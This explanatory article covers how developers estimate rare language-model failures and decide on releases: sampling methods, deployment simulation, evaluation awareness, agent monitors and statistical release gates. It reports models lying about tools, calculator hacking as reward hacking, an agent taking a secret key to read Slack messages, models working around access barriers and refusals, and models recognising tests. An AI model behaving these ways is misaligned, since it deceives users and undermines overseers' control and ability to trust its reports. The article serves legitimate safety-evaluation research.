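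The method matched the estimates from direct sampling while using a tenth to a twentieth as many responses. 500 responses were enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for hallucination and sycophancy on harmless but leading prompts, such as a request to describe an animal that does not exist. The reduction in responses was larger for sycophancy, which was rarer.

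The comparison is weakest for the rarest failures. Angell and colleagues used 10,000 direct responses per prompt as their reference, and a failure with a probability of 1 in 10,000 occurs on average only once in that many responses. Direct sampling could not confirm their far lower estimates, one of which is about 5 in a trillion.

A more basic problem is that steering may make only some kinds of failure more common. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* gives an example for a related method. If the altered model outputs "numbskull" more often than the original does, but "buffoon" no more often, an estimate of how often the original model outputs insults will be too low.

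Importance sampling is correct on average even in such a case, but a single estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose the original model uses "numbskull" and "buffoon" once each in 10,000 responses, so the true rate of insults is 2 in 10,000. Steering raises "numbskull" to once in 10 responses but lowers "buffoon" to once in 100,000. About 99% of tests with 1,000 responses will contain no "buffoon" and will give about half the true rate. In the other 1%, a single "buffoon" counts as 10 insults, and the estimate is about 50 times too high.

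Reichherzer and colleagues tried two ways of estimating rare failure rates in models trained to avoid particular faults, such as insecure code. Their method, ALE, reverses the effect of that training until the fault is common. It then either reweights the failures, as importance sampling does, or measures how fast the failure rate is changing and extrapolates back to the trained model. Reweighting was more accurate when the fault took a single form, while extrapolation avoided large errors when the fault took several forms. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements. With about 1,000 graded responses, ALE could estimate rates down to about 1 in 100,000.

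The evaluator may also need examples of the failure to build the steered model, and a very rare failure may provide none. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training a copy of the model towards the failure with a substitute signal that varies smoothly. The paper tests the method on more than 300 events with probabilities as low as 1 in a billion. In one group of tests, for events rarer than 1 in 10 million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, with training included in the comparison. These events had precise definitions, such as the presence of particular tokens, which made their true probabilities easier to establish. The probability of a harm that only a fallible grader can recognise would be harder to estimate. The tests also used models far smaller than leading chatbots, GPT-2 Small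 and a Gemma 2 model with 2.6 billion parameters.

Other methods don't use a second model. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, repeatedly shift sampling effort towards unfinished responses whose internal signals suggest a failure is coming. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) breaks a rare event into a chain of more common steps. If each of six steps has a probability of 1 in 10, given the step before it, the whole event has a probability of 1 in a million.

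Nazeri and colleagues look for a guaranteed minimum instead of an estimate. A model assigns an exact probability to every possible response, so if a search finds three different harmful responses with probabilities of 0.02%, 0.01% and 0.01%, the elicitation probability must be at least 0.04%. This minimum holds however the search finds the responses, provided the grader is right that they are harmful. But a low minimum doesn't show that the prompt is safe, because the search may have missed most of the harmful responses.

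Nearly all of these methods need access to the model's internal signals or token probabilities. The developer has this access, but an outside evaluator who can only chat with the model is usually limited to direct sampling.

### From tested prompts to unseen ones

Once a developer has an elicitation probability for each test prompt, it can estimate the risk on new ones. Angell and colleagues calculate the chance that at least one of n new prompts has an elicitation probability above a threshold τ:

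1 − F(τ)^n

where F(τ) is the share of test prompts at or below the threshold. If 99.9% of test prompts are at or below 10%, the chance that 1,000 new prompts include one above 10% is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or 63%. Unlike the straight-line method, this formula can't look beyond the worst prompt in the test. If no test prompt exceeds τ, F(τ) is 1 and the forecast risk is zero. Angell and colleagues suggest that their estimates could replace the fixed sentences in the method of Jones and colleagues, which would combine the two approaches.

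The formula was tested on 309 harmful requests, each reworded in 25 ways, giving 7,725 prompts. A random 30% served as the test and the other 70% stood in for deployment. The forecasts were close to the true values, but this was an easy trial because the random split put some versions of almost every request on both sides. The "unseen" prompts were therefore mostly new wordings of requests already in the test.

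Rewording a request can change the risk of a harmful answer. One rewording raised Phi-4's estimated chance of giving one from about 1 in a million to 19%. In a sample of 100 requests, 11% of the original wordings produced a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B within 100 attempts, compared with 61% of the most dangerous rewordings. The rewordings were not designed to defeat the model's safeguards. A low elicitation probability for one wording is therefore weak evidence that the same request is low-risk in other wordings.

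The main objection to all such forecasts is that they assume future prompts will resemble the tested ones. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that the straight-line forecast can fail even if both sets of prompts come from the same source. Suppose 1 prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts will probably contain no such prompt, while a deployment of 10 billion will contain about 100. The line then describes only the common kinds of prompt, and its forecast for the worst prompt in deployment may be far too low.

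Schwarzer and Niekum also tested the forecast on prompts that real users had sent to a chatbot and that a public dataset marks as toxic. They counted a response as a failure if it began with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the highest elicitation probability for all eleven models they tried, compared with 34% of the forecasts in the original experiments. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was about 60 times too low. One likely reason for the worse results is that Jones and colleagues generated all the prompts on a subject from the same instructions, so their prompts were probably more alike than those of real users.

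Scores on common prompts may carry little information about rare ones, so a better forecasting formula would not solve this problem. Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead, by training it until its highest scores follow the line. In two artificial settings with rare, dangerous inputs, this reduced the squared error of the forecast by factors of 14 and 60. But they caution that a model may learn to lower its score without becoming safer, for instance by producing the forbidden text later in its response, where it does not affect the score.

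Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study changes in the kinds of prompts people send. They argue that, for many risks, past prompts should be a reasonable guide to future ones, so a developer can draw its test prompts from earlier usage or from a small trial with real users. They add that the main alternative, searching deliberately for prompts that cause a failure, may find failures too rare ever to occur in practice, or miss common ones by trying the wrong prompts. A developer could also keep updating the forecast after release, when it can see what people ask.

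This reply is fairly convincing for everyday faults in a chatbot with an established audience. It is much weaker for attackers, who change their prompts when the old ones stop working, and for a model whose new abilities lead people to use it in new ways. Jones and colleagues mention both cases and leave them to later research. Their experiments also covered deployments at most 1,000 times the size of the test, but going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real ones requires extrapolating by a factor of a million.

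## Testing a new model on past users' conversations

Test prompts are most likely to resemble future ones if they come from recent user conversations. In *deployment simulation*, a developer takes conversations that users had with its current model and has the candidate model write the next response. The developer then counts the faults in those responses to forecast how often such faults will occur after release.

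Suppose a user asked the current model to compare two pension plans, and then asked whether the second plan was safe. The simulation keeps the conversation up to and including that last question, and replaces the current model's reply to it with the candidate model's.

Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, divide the method into five steps:

1. Pick users' messages at random from recent conversations. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and discard the rest.
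2. Have the candidate model write the next response, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Run an automated audit of the new responses to look for kinds of fault that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any new faults to the list, fix the grading instructions for each fault, and calculate how often it occurs.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

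The last step makes it possible to check the forecast. The failure rate on a deliberately hard benchmark can't be checked this way, because it isn't expected to match the rate in everyday use.

The simulation is still artificial because the candidate continues a conversation that an older model helped write, and the user never reacts to the new response. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments, but this did not meaningfully improve their estimates.

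### Four releases and 20 faults

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 200,000 came from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. All four were the versions that reason before answering. The researchers tracked 20 faults. Eleven were kinds of harmful content, such as hate, help with violent crime and encouragement of emotional dependence. The other nine mostly concerned the model's honesty about its work, such as inventing the results of a tool or claiming to have finished a task. GPT-5 graded the responses.

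The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered their forecasts publicly on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered revised forecasts on 20 April, a day before they first looked at the real rates, so they couldn't have fitted the revised forecasts to the results. But anyone deciding whether to release GPT-5.4 would have had only the March forecasts.

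Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One used OpenAI's existing hard tests, which consist of real conversations that earlier models handled badly and cover nine of the content faults. The other assumed that each fault would stay as common as it was with the previous model, which requires no testing of the candidate.

### More or less common?

Three new models and nine content faults give 27 changes to predict. In 13 of them, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these 13 (92%), and the hard tests did so in 7 (54%). Across all 27, the simulation was right 20 times and the hard tests 16.

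Three of the hard tests' six misses concerned extremism. None of the models failed any of the extremism prompts, so the tests predicted no change, which counted as a miss. Excluding extremism, the simulation was right about 9 of 10 changes and the hard tests about 7. Counting the predictions of no change as misses is defensible, since the real rate of extremist content rose more than fivefold between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 while the hard tests showed no change. But the comparison rests on few cases. The two methods disagreed on only 5 of the 13 changes, though the simulation was right about all 5.

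### How common?

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts of fault rates were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. For a real rate of 10 per 100,000 responses, that would mean a forecast of 15 or 6.7. The forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but a forecast of no change would probably correlate well too, because some faults are far more common than others.

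The table shows eight of the 20 faults for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 responses. "Fabricated facts" covers only statements that the model presented as true although its own reasoning indicated otherwise.

| Fault | Rate with GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
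| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly forecast that lies about tools would triple. It also forecast that fabricated facts would halve, but they became more common.

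Overall, the simulation did no better than assuming that nothing would change. It was closer for 11 of the 20 faults, but its average score was slightly worse, and it was not significantly more accurate (p = 0.66). Forecasts scored worse the less probability they gave to the observed number of faults.

Williams and colleagues point out that many rates hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which favours a forecast of no change. The simulation was closer than that forecast for 8 of the 11 faults whose rate changed at least 1.5-fold, and for 3 of the other 9. Large changes matter most to a developer, but this comparison is biased towards the simulation, because a forecast of no change is wrong by at least 1.5-fold on every fault selected for changing that much. The developer also doesn't know before release which faults those will be.

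The simulation did better against the hard tests, with a closer forecast than theirs for 6 of 9 faults (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues caution against treating this as confirmation, because they corrected a mistake in the hard tests' forecasts after seeing the results. They also corrected GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts, which they had entered as 74 instead of 267.7. Both corrections made their own method look worse.

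### Calculator hacking

The simulation's largest error for GPT-5.4 was on *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browsing tool to do arithmetic but presents this as a search. For example, a user might ask what 17.5% of 2,340 is and be shown a web search, when the model only used the browser as a calculator. The answer may well be right, but the user is misled about its source. OpenAI regards this as a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn rewards in training without doing what the developer intended.

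Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues found that their automated audit would have discovered it before the model's release, even though the older conversations contained no examples. This is an important advantage over a fixed list of tests, since nobody had thought to test for this fault. However, the evidence is limited to one fairly common fault, found in retrospect.

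For GPT-5.4, the simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Assuming no change would have given 11.0, about a third of the real rate. A developer who trusted the simulation would have expected the rate to fall by about 85%, but it roughly tripled.

To find out where such errors come from, Williams and colleagues ran a second simulation after release, in which GPT-5.4 answered messages from its own users' conversations. The overall error then splits into two parts:

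forecast / real rate = (forecast / second simulation) × (second simulation / real rate)

The forecast's error has two parts, one from the sample of conversations and one from the environment. A second simulation separates them by running the same model under the same artificial conditions on new conversations instead of old ones. The gap between the forecast and the second simulation comes from the sample, and the gap between the second simulation and the real rate comes from differences between the simulated conditions and the real product. Suppose the forecast is 45, the second simulation gives 30 and the real rate is 60. The sample multiplies the forecast by 1.5 and the environment halves it, so the forecast ends up 25% too low. Because the two errors can partly cancel, a good forecast does not prove that the simulation was realistic.

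The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of only about 2.5, so the environment must account for at least an eightfold error on calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated responses with different software from what serves real users. They say they have since fixed this. If they are right, later forecasts should be noticeably better, but the error still limits how far anyone can rely on the published version.

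Using more recent conversations might reduce the error from the sample. Fault rates typically varied more from week to week for the same model than from one model to the next. Changes to system prompts during those weeks may explain some of this variation.

### When a model recognises a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that its input is a test and not a real request. It matters because the model may then behave differently. If a model takes a share a of the test prompts for tests, fails on a share r of those, and fails on a share u of the others, the measured failure rate is

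a · r + (1 − a) · u

Suppose a model fails on 1% of the inputs it classifies as tests and 4% of those it classifies as real. If it classifies 99% of test prompts correctly, its measured failure rate is 1.03%. If it misclassifies 5% of real requests as tests, its failure rate in everyday use is 3.85%, almost four times as high. Testing can also overstate the failure rate, because a model may be more careless in an environment it classifies as fake than it would be with real files.

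To measure evaluation awareness, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write responses in real conversations, simulated ones and six groups of traditional tests. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 then read each transcript and judged whether it came from a test. Other graders read the model's written reasoning, its *chain of thought*, for statements that it was in a test of its alignment (how well it behaves as its developers intend) and for any thoughts about how someone would grade or monitor it. Williams and colleagues report these results:

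| Transcripts | Judged to be tests | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about grading or monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Alignment tests (two groups) | 99.99–100% | 1.2–26.8% | 61.9–76.0% |
| Ability tests (four groups) | 98.9–100% | 0% | 0.8–29.1% |

The detector relied largely on obvious clues such as exam-style questions. The real conversations it misclassified as tests mostly involved people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

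A rate near 100% shows that the model can identify a test when asked, but not that it noticed while answering or that its behaviour changed. The two columns on reasoning come closer to showing this, and they vary much more between tests. The comparison also leaves out OpenAI's hard tests, which come from real conversations too. OpenAI says that tests built this way do not have the problem. Realistic prompts may therefore matter more than representative sampling.

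The slightly lower figures for simulated conversations are not necessarily a good sign. In a forum discussion of the paper by Williams and colleagues, one commenter notes that models tend to mention testing when a tool returns an error or a file changes unexpectedly, in both real and simulated use. The commenter thinks this explains why awareness of testing was lower in simulations without simulated tools.

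### Simulating an agent's tools

A coding agent may call its tools hundreds of times in one task to read files, run programs and contact other services. The developer can rarely restore all of these to their earlier state. An unreleased model with access to the live systems could delete the data or leak the passwords that the test is supposed to protect.

Williams and colleagues had another language model write the tools' replies instead. For realism, they gave it the original transcript, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool replies, and read-only access to network services. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's programming agent. A judge, also a language model, was shown the real and simulated versions of the last turn and asked to pick the real one. It picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time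 when the simulator had none of the extra material and 49.5% when it had all of it, close to the 50% expected if the judge couldn't tell them apart. But the researchers had refined the simulator over eight rounds against this kind of judge, so a different judge might detect more of the simulated turns.

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal Codex tasks with both the new model and the older GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the GPT-6 Astra system card. A monitor graded the last turn of each task for misaligned behaviour on a scale from 0 to 4. Level 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

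GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above (0.063% of tasks), compared with 73 (0.135%) for GPT-5.6 Sol, a 53% reduction. With so few flags, the true reduction could plausibly be from about 30% to 70%. In one flagged case, a user asked GPT-6 Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. The model took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking permission. Less serious flags also became less common overall, but GPT-6 Astra searched for credentials more often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

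At rates this low, the monitor's mistakes can distort the comparison. If it wrongly flagged 1 task in 3,000 for each model, about 18 of GPT-6 Astra's 34 flags would be false. Subtracting 18 from both totals would leave 16 flags for GPT-6 Astra and 55 for the other model, so the real improvement would be larger than 53%.

This simulation was less convincing than the earlier one. The judge mistook GPT-6 Astra's simulated turns for the real ones 42.6% of the time. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original transcripts, which came from several models. Williams and colleagues found a close match for GPT-5.2 in chat, but this simulation did not produce one.

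To check whether this awareness could explain the improvement, OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning showed signs of it. GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This is reassuring, but the check misses any awareness that doesn't appear in the written reasoning. OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning reveals less about misbehaviour than its predecessor's.

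OpenAI treats these results as evidence about use inside the company, because outside users set different tasks. It later replayed 50,319 tasks with GPT-6 Sol, which received 42 serious flags, compared with 66 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Answers that depend on who is asking

Many chatbots store facts about their users and use them in later conversations. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) argue in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* that standard tests miss the effects of this personalisation because they send each question to a model with no memory of any user.

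The researchers recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States. Each participant logged in to their own account, pasted in 13 prompts one at a time, and copied the answers into a survey. Nine prompts asked for recommendations, such as films or restaurants, and four came from standard benchmarks on medicine and ethics. The researchers also sent the prompts repeatedly to the same two models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, without a user account.

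For all nine recommendation prompts, answers varied more between logged-in users than between repeated tests. When the prompt asked for companies the user might like, the models named Tesla in 93% of tests without an account but for 35% of real users. On one medical question, the answers real users received covered all four options, including some that never appeared in the standard tests.

Wang and colleagues then asked the models 514 questions from a knowledge benchmark, giving them a short personal profile or an unrelated past conversation for each invented user. A model's scores varied across ten such users by about as much as the 3.7 percentage points between first and fifth place on a public leaderboard. With every invented user, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored below its lowest score without one.

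The study shows that an answer can depend on the account, but it is weaker evidence about safety. None of the 13 prompts tested for a dangerous response, and the researchers chose the benchmark questions because the answers already varied. About half of the people who started the survey dropped out. Chat apps also add their own system prompts, so personalisation may not explain the whole difference. Wang and colleagues are concerned that a model might become less safe for a child as it learns about the child, which is plausible, but they did not test this.

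Replayed conversations partly address this criticism because they contain real users' words and all the earlier messages, which a single benchmark question lacks. They capture the remaining context only as far as the simulation restores what the app knew about the user, such as saved memories and personal instructions. To protect privacy, OpenAI removes identifying information before using the conversations, which makes this context harder to restore.

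The check after release indirectly tests the effect of personalisation, because real users get personalised answers. If the simulation left out personalisation that greatly changed how common a fault was, the forecast would be wrong. Most forecasts were fairly close, so the effect on average fault rates is probably modest for most of the 20 faults. But an average can hide large differences between users. A rate of 50 per 100,000 could mean the same small risk for everyone, or a 5% fault rate for 1 user in 100 and none for the rest. To detect the second pattern, a developer would have to replay many conversations from the same users, or use invented profiles as Wang and colleagues recommend.

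### Conversations and faults that the sample misses

The study used conversations only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It also excluded temporary chats, business accounts, conversations through outside developers' software and, for technical reasons, any conversation with an attached file. People who opt out or choose a temporary chat may be discussing more sensitive matters, and a model might handle a scanned contract worse than a typed question. The forecasts and the real rates both came from this filtered sample, so even a perfect match would not show how the model behaves in the excluded conversations.

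Old conversations also can't contain requests that only the new model makes possible, and replaying them can miss rare failures. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations in which failures are likely and then correcting for the imbalance, much as importance sampling does. They still consider red teaming and other targeted tests necessary for rare failures.

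For GPT-5.4, the researchers calculated how rare a new kind of fault could be before their audit of real conversations might miss it. They assumed that the audit would detect any fault that occurred at least ten times in 700,000 conversations. A fault with a true rate of about 0.003% would occur 20 times on average, with only a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. The audit found no new kind of fault, which suggests that none had a rate above about 0.003%. The weak point is the assumption about the audit, because the researchers have demonstrated its sensitivity only on calculator hacking.

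### A public substitute for outsiders

Researchers outside OpenAI can't repeat the study, because the conversations are private and the company publishes only overall rates. They could instead use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators offered people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for permission to release their anonymised chats.

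Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of three models. The resulting estimates of fault rates were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from OpenAI's own recent conversations. The WildChat estimates correctly predicted which of two models would show less of a fault 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They give a rough idea of which faults are common, but are too unreliable to settle a close comparison between two models.

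Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models. On WildChat conversations, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at a rate similar to that in real use, although the conversations were more than a year older than the model. Errors in the WildChat estimates were about 37 times larger for six faults connected with tools and longer tasks than for the other faults. A few very large errors probably account for most of that difference, since 95% of all the estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. WildChat conversations are also short. About two thirds of the sample had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

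Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error on faults that depend on it rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect was largest for concealed uncertainty, where Sheahan and Carroll found the error roughly tripled.

Public conversations also let researchers compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll ran 15 models from four developers on 10,000 WildChat prompts and had GPT-5.4 flag responses it judged misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that audits models in invented high-stakes scenarios, and the two methods ranked those models almost identically. Sheahan and Carroll are unsure why. Everyday chats may reveal something about how models behave when the stakes are high, or Petri's overall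 score may mostly reflect ordinary faults.

They also acknowledge that an OpenAI grader may favour OpenAI's models. Replacing the grader with o3 hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this result does little to rule out a shared bias. Repeating the grading with another company's model would be a better check.

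## Turning test results into a release decision

Suppose a candidate model invents facts in 4% of its responses on a test. A developer who tolerates up to 5% would release it, but one who requires a new model to do no worse than the current one would block it if the current model's rate is 3%. If the developer has set no rule for the test, the result can't block the release.

Release gates take several forms:

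| Gate | The candidate passes if | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute limit | Its failure rate is below a stated figure | The right figure depends on how hard the prompts are |
| No regression | It does no worse than the current model | The current model may already be bad |
| Zero tolerance | Nobody finds a single case of a named fault | A short test is easier to pass than a long one |
| Expert judgement | Named people approve it after examining the evidence | Outsiders can't easily repeat or check the decision |

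The same score can pass one of these gates and fail another. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on a workplace task in which the model had just hit a barrier, such as an access-denied error. The model failed if it looked for a way around the barrier. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. GPT-6 Astra would easily pass a no-regression gate, but it would fail an absolute limit of 10%. OpenAI released the model, so if the test had an absolute limit, it was above 19%. The company notes that the test mostly covers low-stakes situations and leaves out product safeguards that would plausibly stop many of these attempts.

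In a similar test, a second model refused permission for a risky command. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none, so Astra would pass even a release gate that allows no failures. But whether a model passes such a gate depends heavily on the number of prompts. A model that shows a fault once in 1,000 responses has a 74% chance of showing none in 300 prompts, but only a 5% chance of showing none in 3,000. The developer therefore has to fix the number of prompts in advance. Someone also has to confirm each flagged case, or a single grading error could block a sound model.

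Developers run many tests on every candidate and record the scores without using them as gates, so a poor score does not stop a release. Starting a test this way makes sense when its results are noisy or nobody knows yet what a good score looks like. The risk is that the score gets worse with each release and nobody has to act on it.

Until May 2025, OpenAI's tests for hallucination and deception mostly could not block a launch. The flattering GPT-4o update then led the company to make such faults possible grounds for blocking one. OpenAI also committed to blocking launches based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" even when A/B tests look good. This removes two common excuses for launching anyway, that the measure is imperfect and that users like the model. But a qualitative signal has no pass mark, so someone still has to decide how worried testers must be to block a launch.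 A developer could make these judgements easier to check by having testers write down their verdicts before seeing any scores, and later counting how often their doubts proved right.

### Adding up scores or requiring every pass

A developer with many test results has to combine them. Suppose it compares a candidate with the current model on three measures and gives each a weight. The current model's win rate is 50%, because a model compared with itself would win half the time.

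| Measure | Weight | Current model | Candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against the current model | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| Responses without a hallucination | 40% | 97% | 94% |
| Outputs in the required format | 20% | 98% | 98% |
| Weighted total | | 78.4 | 80.4 |

The candidate has the higher total, so a developer who decides by the total would release it. But its hallucination rate is 6%, twice the current model's 3%. If the prompts are representative, 300,000 more responses in every 10 million will contain a hallucination. The candidate would still have the higher total at any hallucination rate below 11%.

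Now suppose the developer treats the hallucination test as critical, with a limit of 4%, and releases a candidate only if it passes every critical test. The candidate fails regardless of its win rate, which the developer would use only to choose among candidates that pass.

Weighting hallucination more than about 2.7 times as heavily as win rate would also reverse the verdict here, but a candidate with an even higher win rate could overcome that weight too. With the equal weights in the table, one more percentage point of win rate offsets one more hallucination in every 100 responses. A weighted total is reasonable if the developer would accept such a trade at some rate, as it might for tone and speed, but the developer needs a gate for any fault that no gain elsewhere would justify.

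Requiring a model to pass every test can block a safer model over a minor failure. Suppose a candidate gives dangerous medical advice half as often as the current model but misses a formatting limit by a tenth of a percentage point. A strict rule would block the candidate and leave users with the more dangerous model. The list of critical tests should therefore be short, and the other results should be combined into a total score or sent to a reviewer.

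### Has the candidate become worse?

A no-regression gate has to distinguish a real decline from bad luck. Let p₁ be the current model's failure rate and p₂ the candidate's. For a two-sided test with a 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% power, the number of prompts needed for each model is approximately

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

If failures rise from 1% to 2%, n is about 2,300. If they rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, it is about 23,500.

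Testing both models on the same prompts can reduce the number of prompts needed, because only prompts on which one model fails and the other succeeds help determine which is worse. The formula assumes that the two models' failures are unrelated. If the candidate also fails on half of the prompts that the current model fails, about 1,600 prompts are enough to detect the rise from 1% to 2%.

Many developers pass a candidate if the test shows "no statistically significant regression". A smaller test makes this rule easier to satisfy. With 500 prompts per model, a candidate whose failure rate doubled from 1% to 2% would still pass about three-quarters of the time. In a test with images, GPT-6 Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on hateful content, and OpenAI noted that the decline was not statistically significant. A confidence interval would show how large a decline the test could have missed.

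A *non-inferiority test* reverses the usual burden of proof by requiring evidence that the candidate model is not unacceptably worse than the baseline. Statisticians developed it for trials of new drugs that may be cheaper or have fewer side effects than the old ones and only have to work about as well. The developer first chooses a margin, the largest increase in failures it would accept. The candidate passes only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the increase lies below that margin.

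Suppose the current model fails on 20 of 2,000 prompts and the candidate fails on 26 of 2,000. The failure rate rises by 0.3 percentage points, with a confidence interval from about −0.4 to 1.0. The candidate passes the usual no-regression gate because the interval includes zero. It fails a non-inferiority test with a margin of 0.5 points because the true increase could plausibly be as large as 1 point.

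This approach requires a larger test. The table is for a case where both models fail on 1% of prompts and the developer wants an 80% chance of passing a candidate exactly as good as the current model.

| Margin | Prompts per model |
|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | about 1,550 |
| 0.5 percentage points | about 6,200 |
| 0.2 percentage points | about 39,000 |

Even then, the test blocks an equally good candidate one time in five. To reduce that to one in ten with a margin of 0.5 points, the developer needs about 8,300 prompts per model instead of 6,200. A tight margin therefore takes more time and sometimes blocks a good model, while a loose one lets models with real declines pass.

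Small permitted declines can also add up. If a developer ships five updates, each 0.5 percentage points worse than the one before, the failure rate could rise from 1% to 3.5% without any update exceeding the margin. Drug researchers call this problem *biocreep*. Comparing every candidate with the same older model prevents it, and so does setting an absolute limit on the failure rate.

### Forty tests at once

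Suppose a developer runs 40 independent checks on a candidate that is no worse than the current model on any of them. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95^40 ≈ 87%

A rule that every check must pass would therefore block this candidate 87% of the time. (If the checks are two-sided, half the false alarms are apparent improvements, and the chance of at least one apparent regression is about 64%.) Staff would soon learn to ignore alarms, including real ones.

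The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of checks. Each of the 40 checks raises an alarm only if a difference that large would arise by chance less than 0.125% of the time. This keeps the risk of any false alarm below 5%, but it makes real declines harder to detect. With 2,300 prompts per model, the chance of detecting a rise in failures from 1% to 2% falls from 80% to about a third. Getting back to 80% requires about 4,900 prompts per model for every check.

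The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms, for example to 10%, which allows an occasional false alarm but finds more of the real declines. This suits a team that will investigate each alarm anyway, but it is less suitable for an automatic block, because one false alarm is enough to stop a release.

Another option is to repeat any check that raises an alarm, using new prompts, and block the release only if the repeat also raises one. The chance that at least one of the 40 checks gives two false alarms in a row is about 10%. A real doubling from 1% to 2% has a 64% chance of being detected both times, nearly twice the chance under Bonferroni with the same initial test. A candidate with no real declines would need about two of the 40 checks repeated on average, so the delay is modest. The developer needs to keep some prompts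 unused for the repeats.

How strictly to correct for multiple comparisons should depend on the fault being tested. For a test of lethal medical doses, missing a real decline is much worse than delaying release a few days over a false alarm, so a developer might leave that check uncorrected and have people read every failure. A strict correction makes more sense for 30 checks on headings and bullet points.

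### Gates at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

Some gates add requirements instead of blocking a model outright. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for abilities that could cause severe harm. If a model reaches High, OpenAI must sufficiently minimise the associated risks before deploying it. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also do this during development.

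GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach Critical, which it did in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still released the model two days after publishing this assessment, but the result meant it had to strengthen its safeguards first.

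The word "sufficiently" means the framework relies on expert judgement as well as a threshold. An internal group of OpenAI leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends which safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership, which is also responsible for running the business, makes the final decision to approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions.

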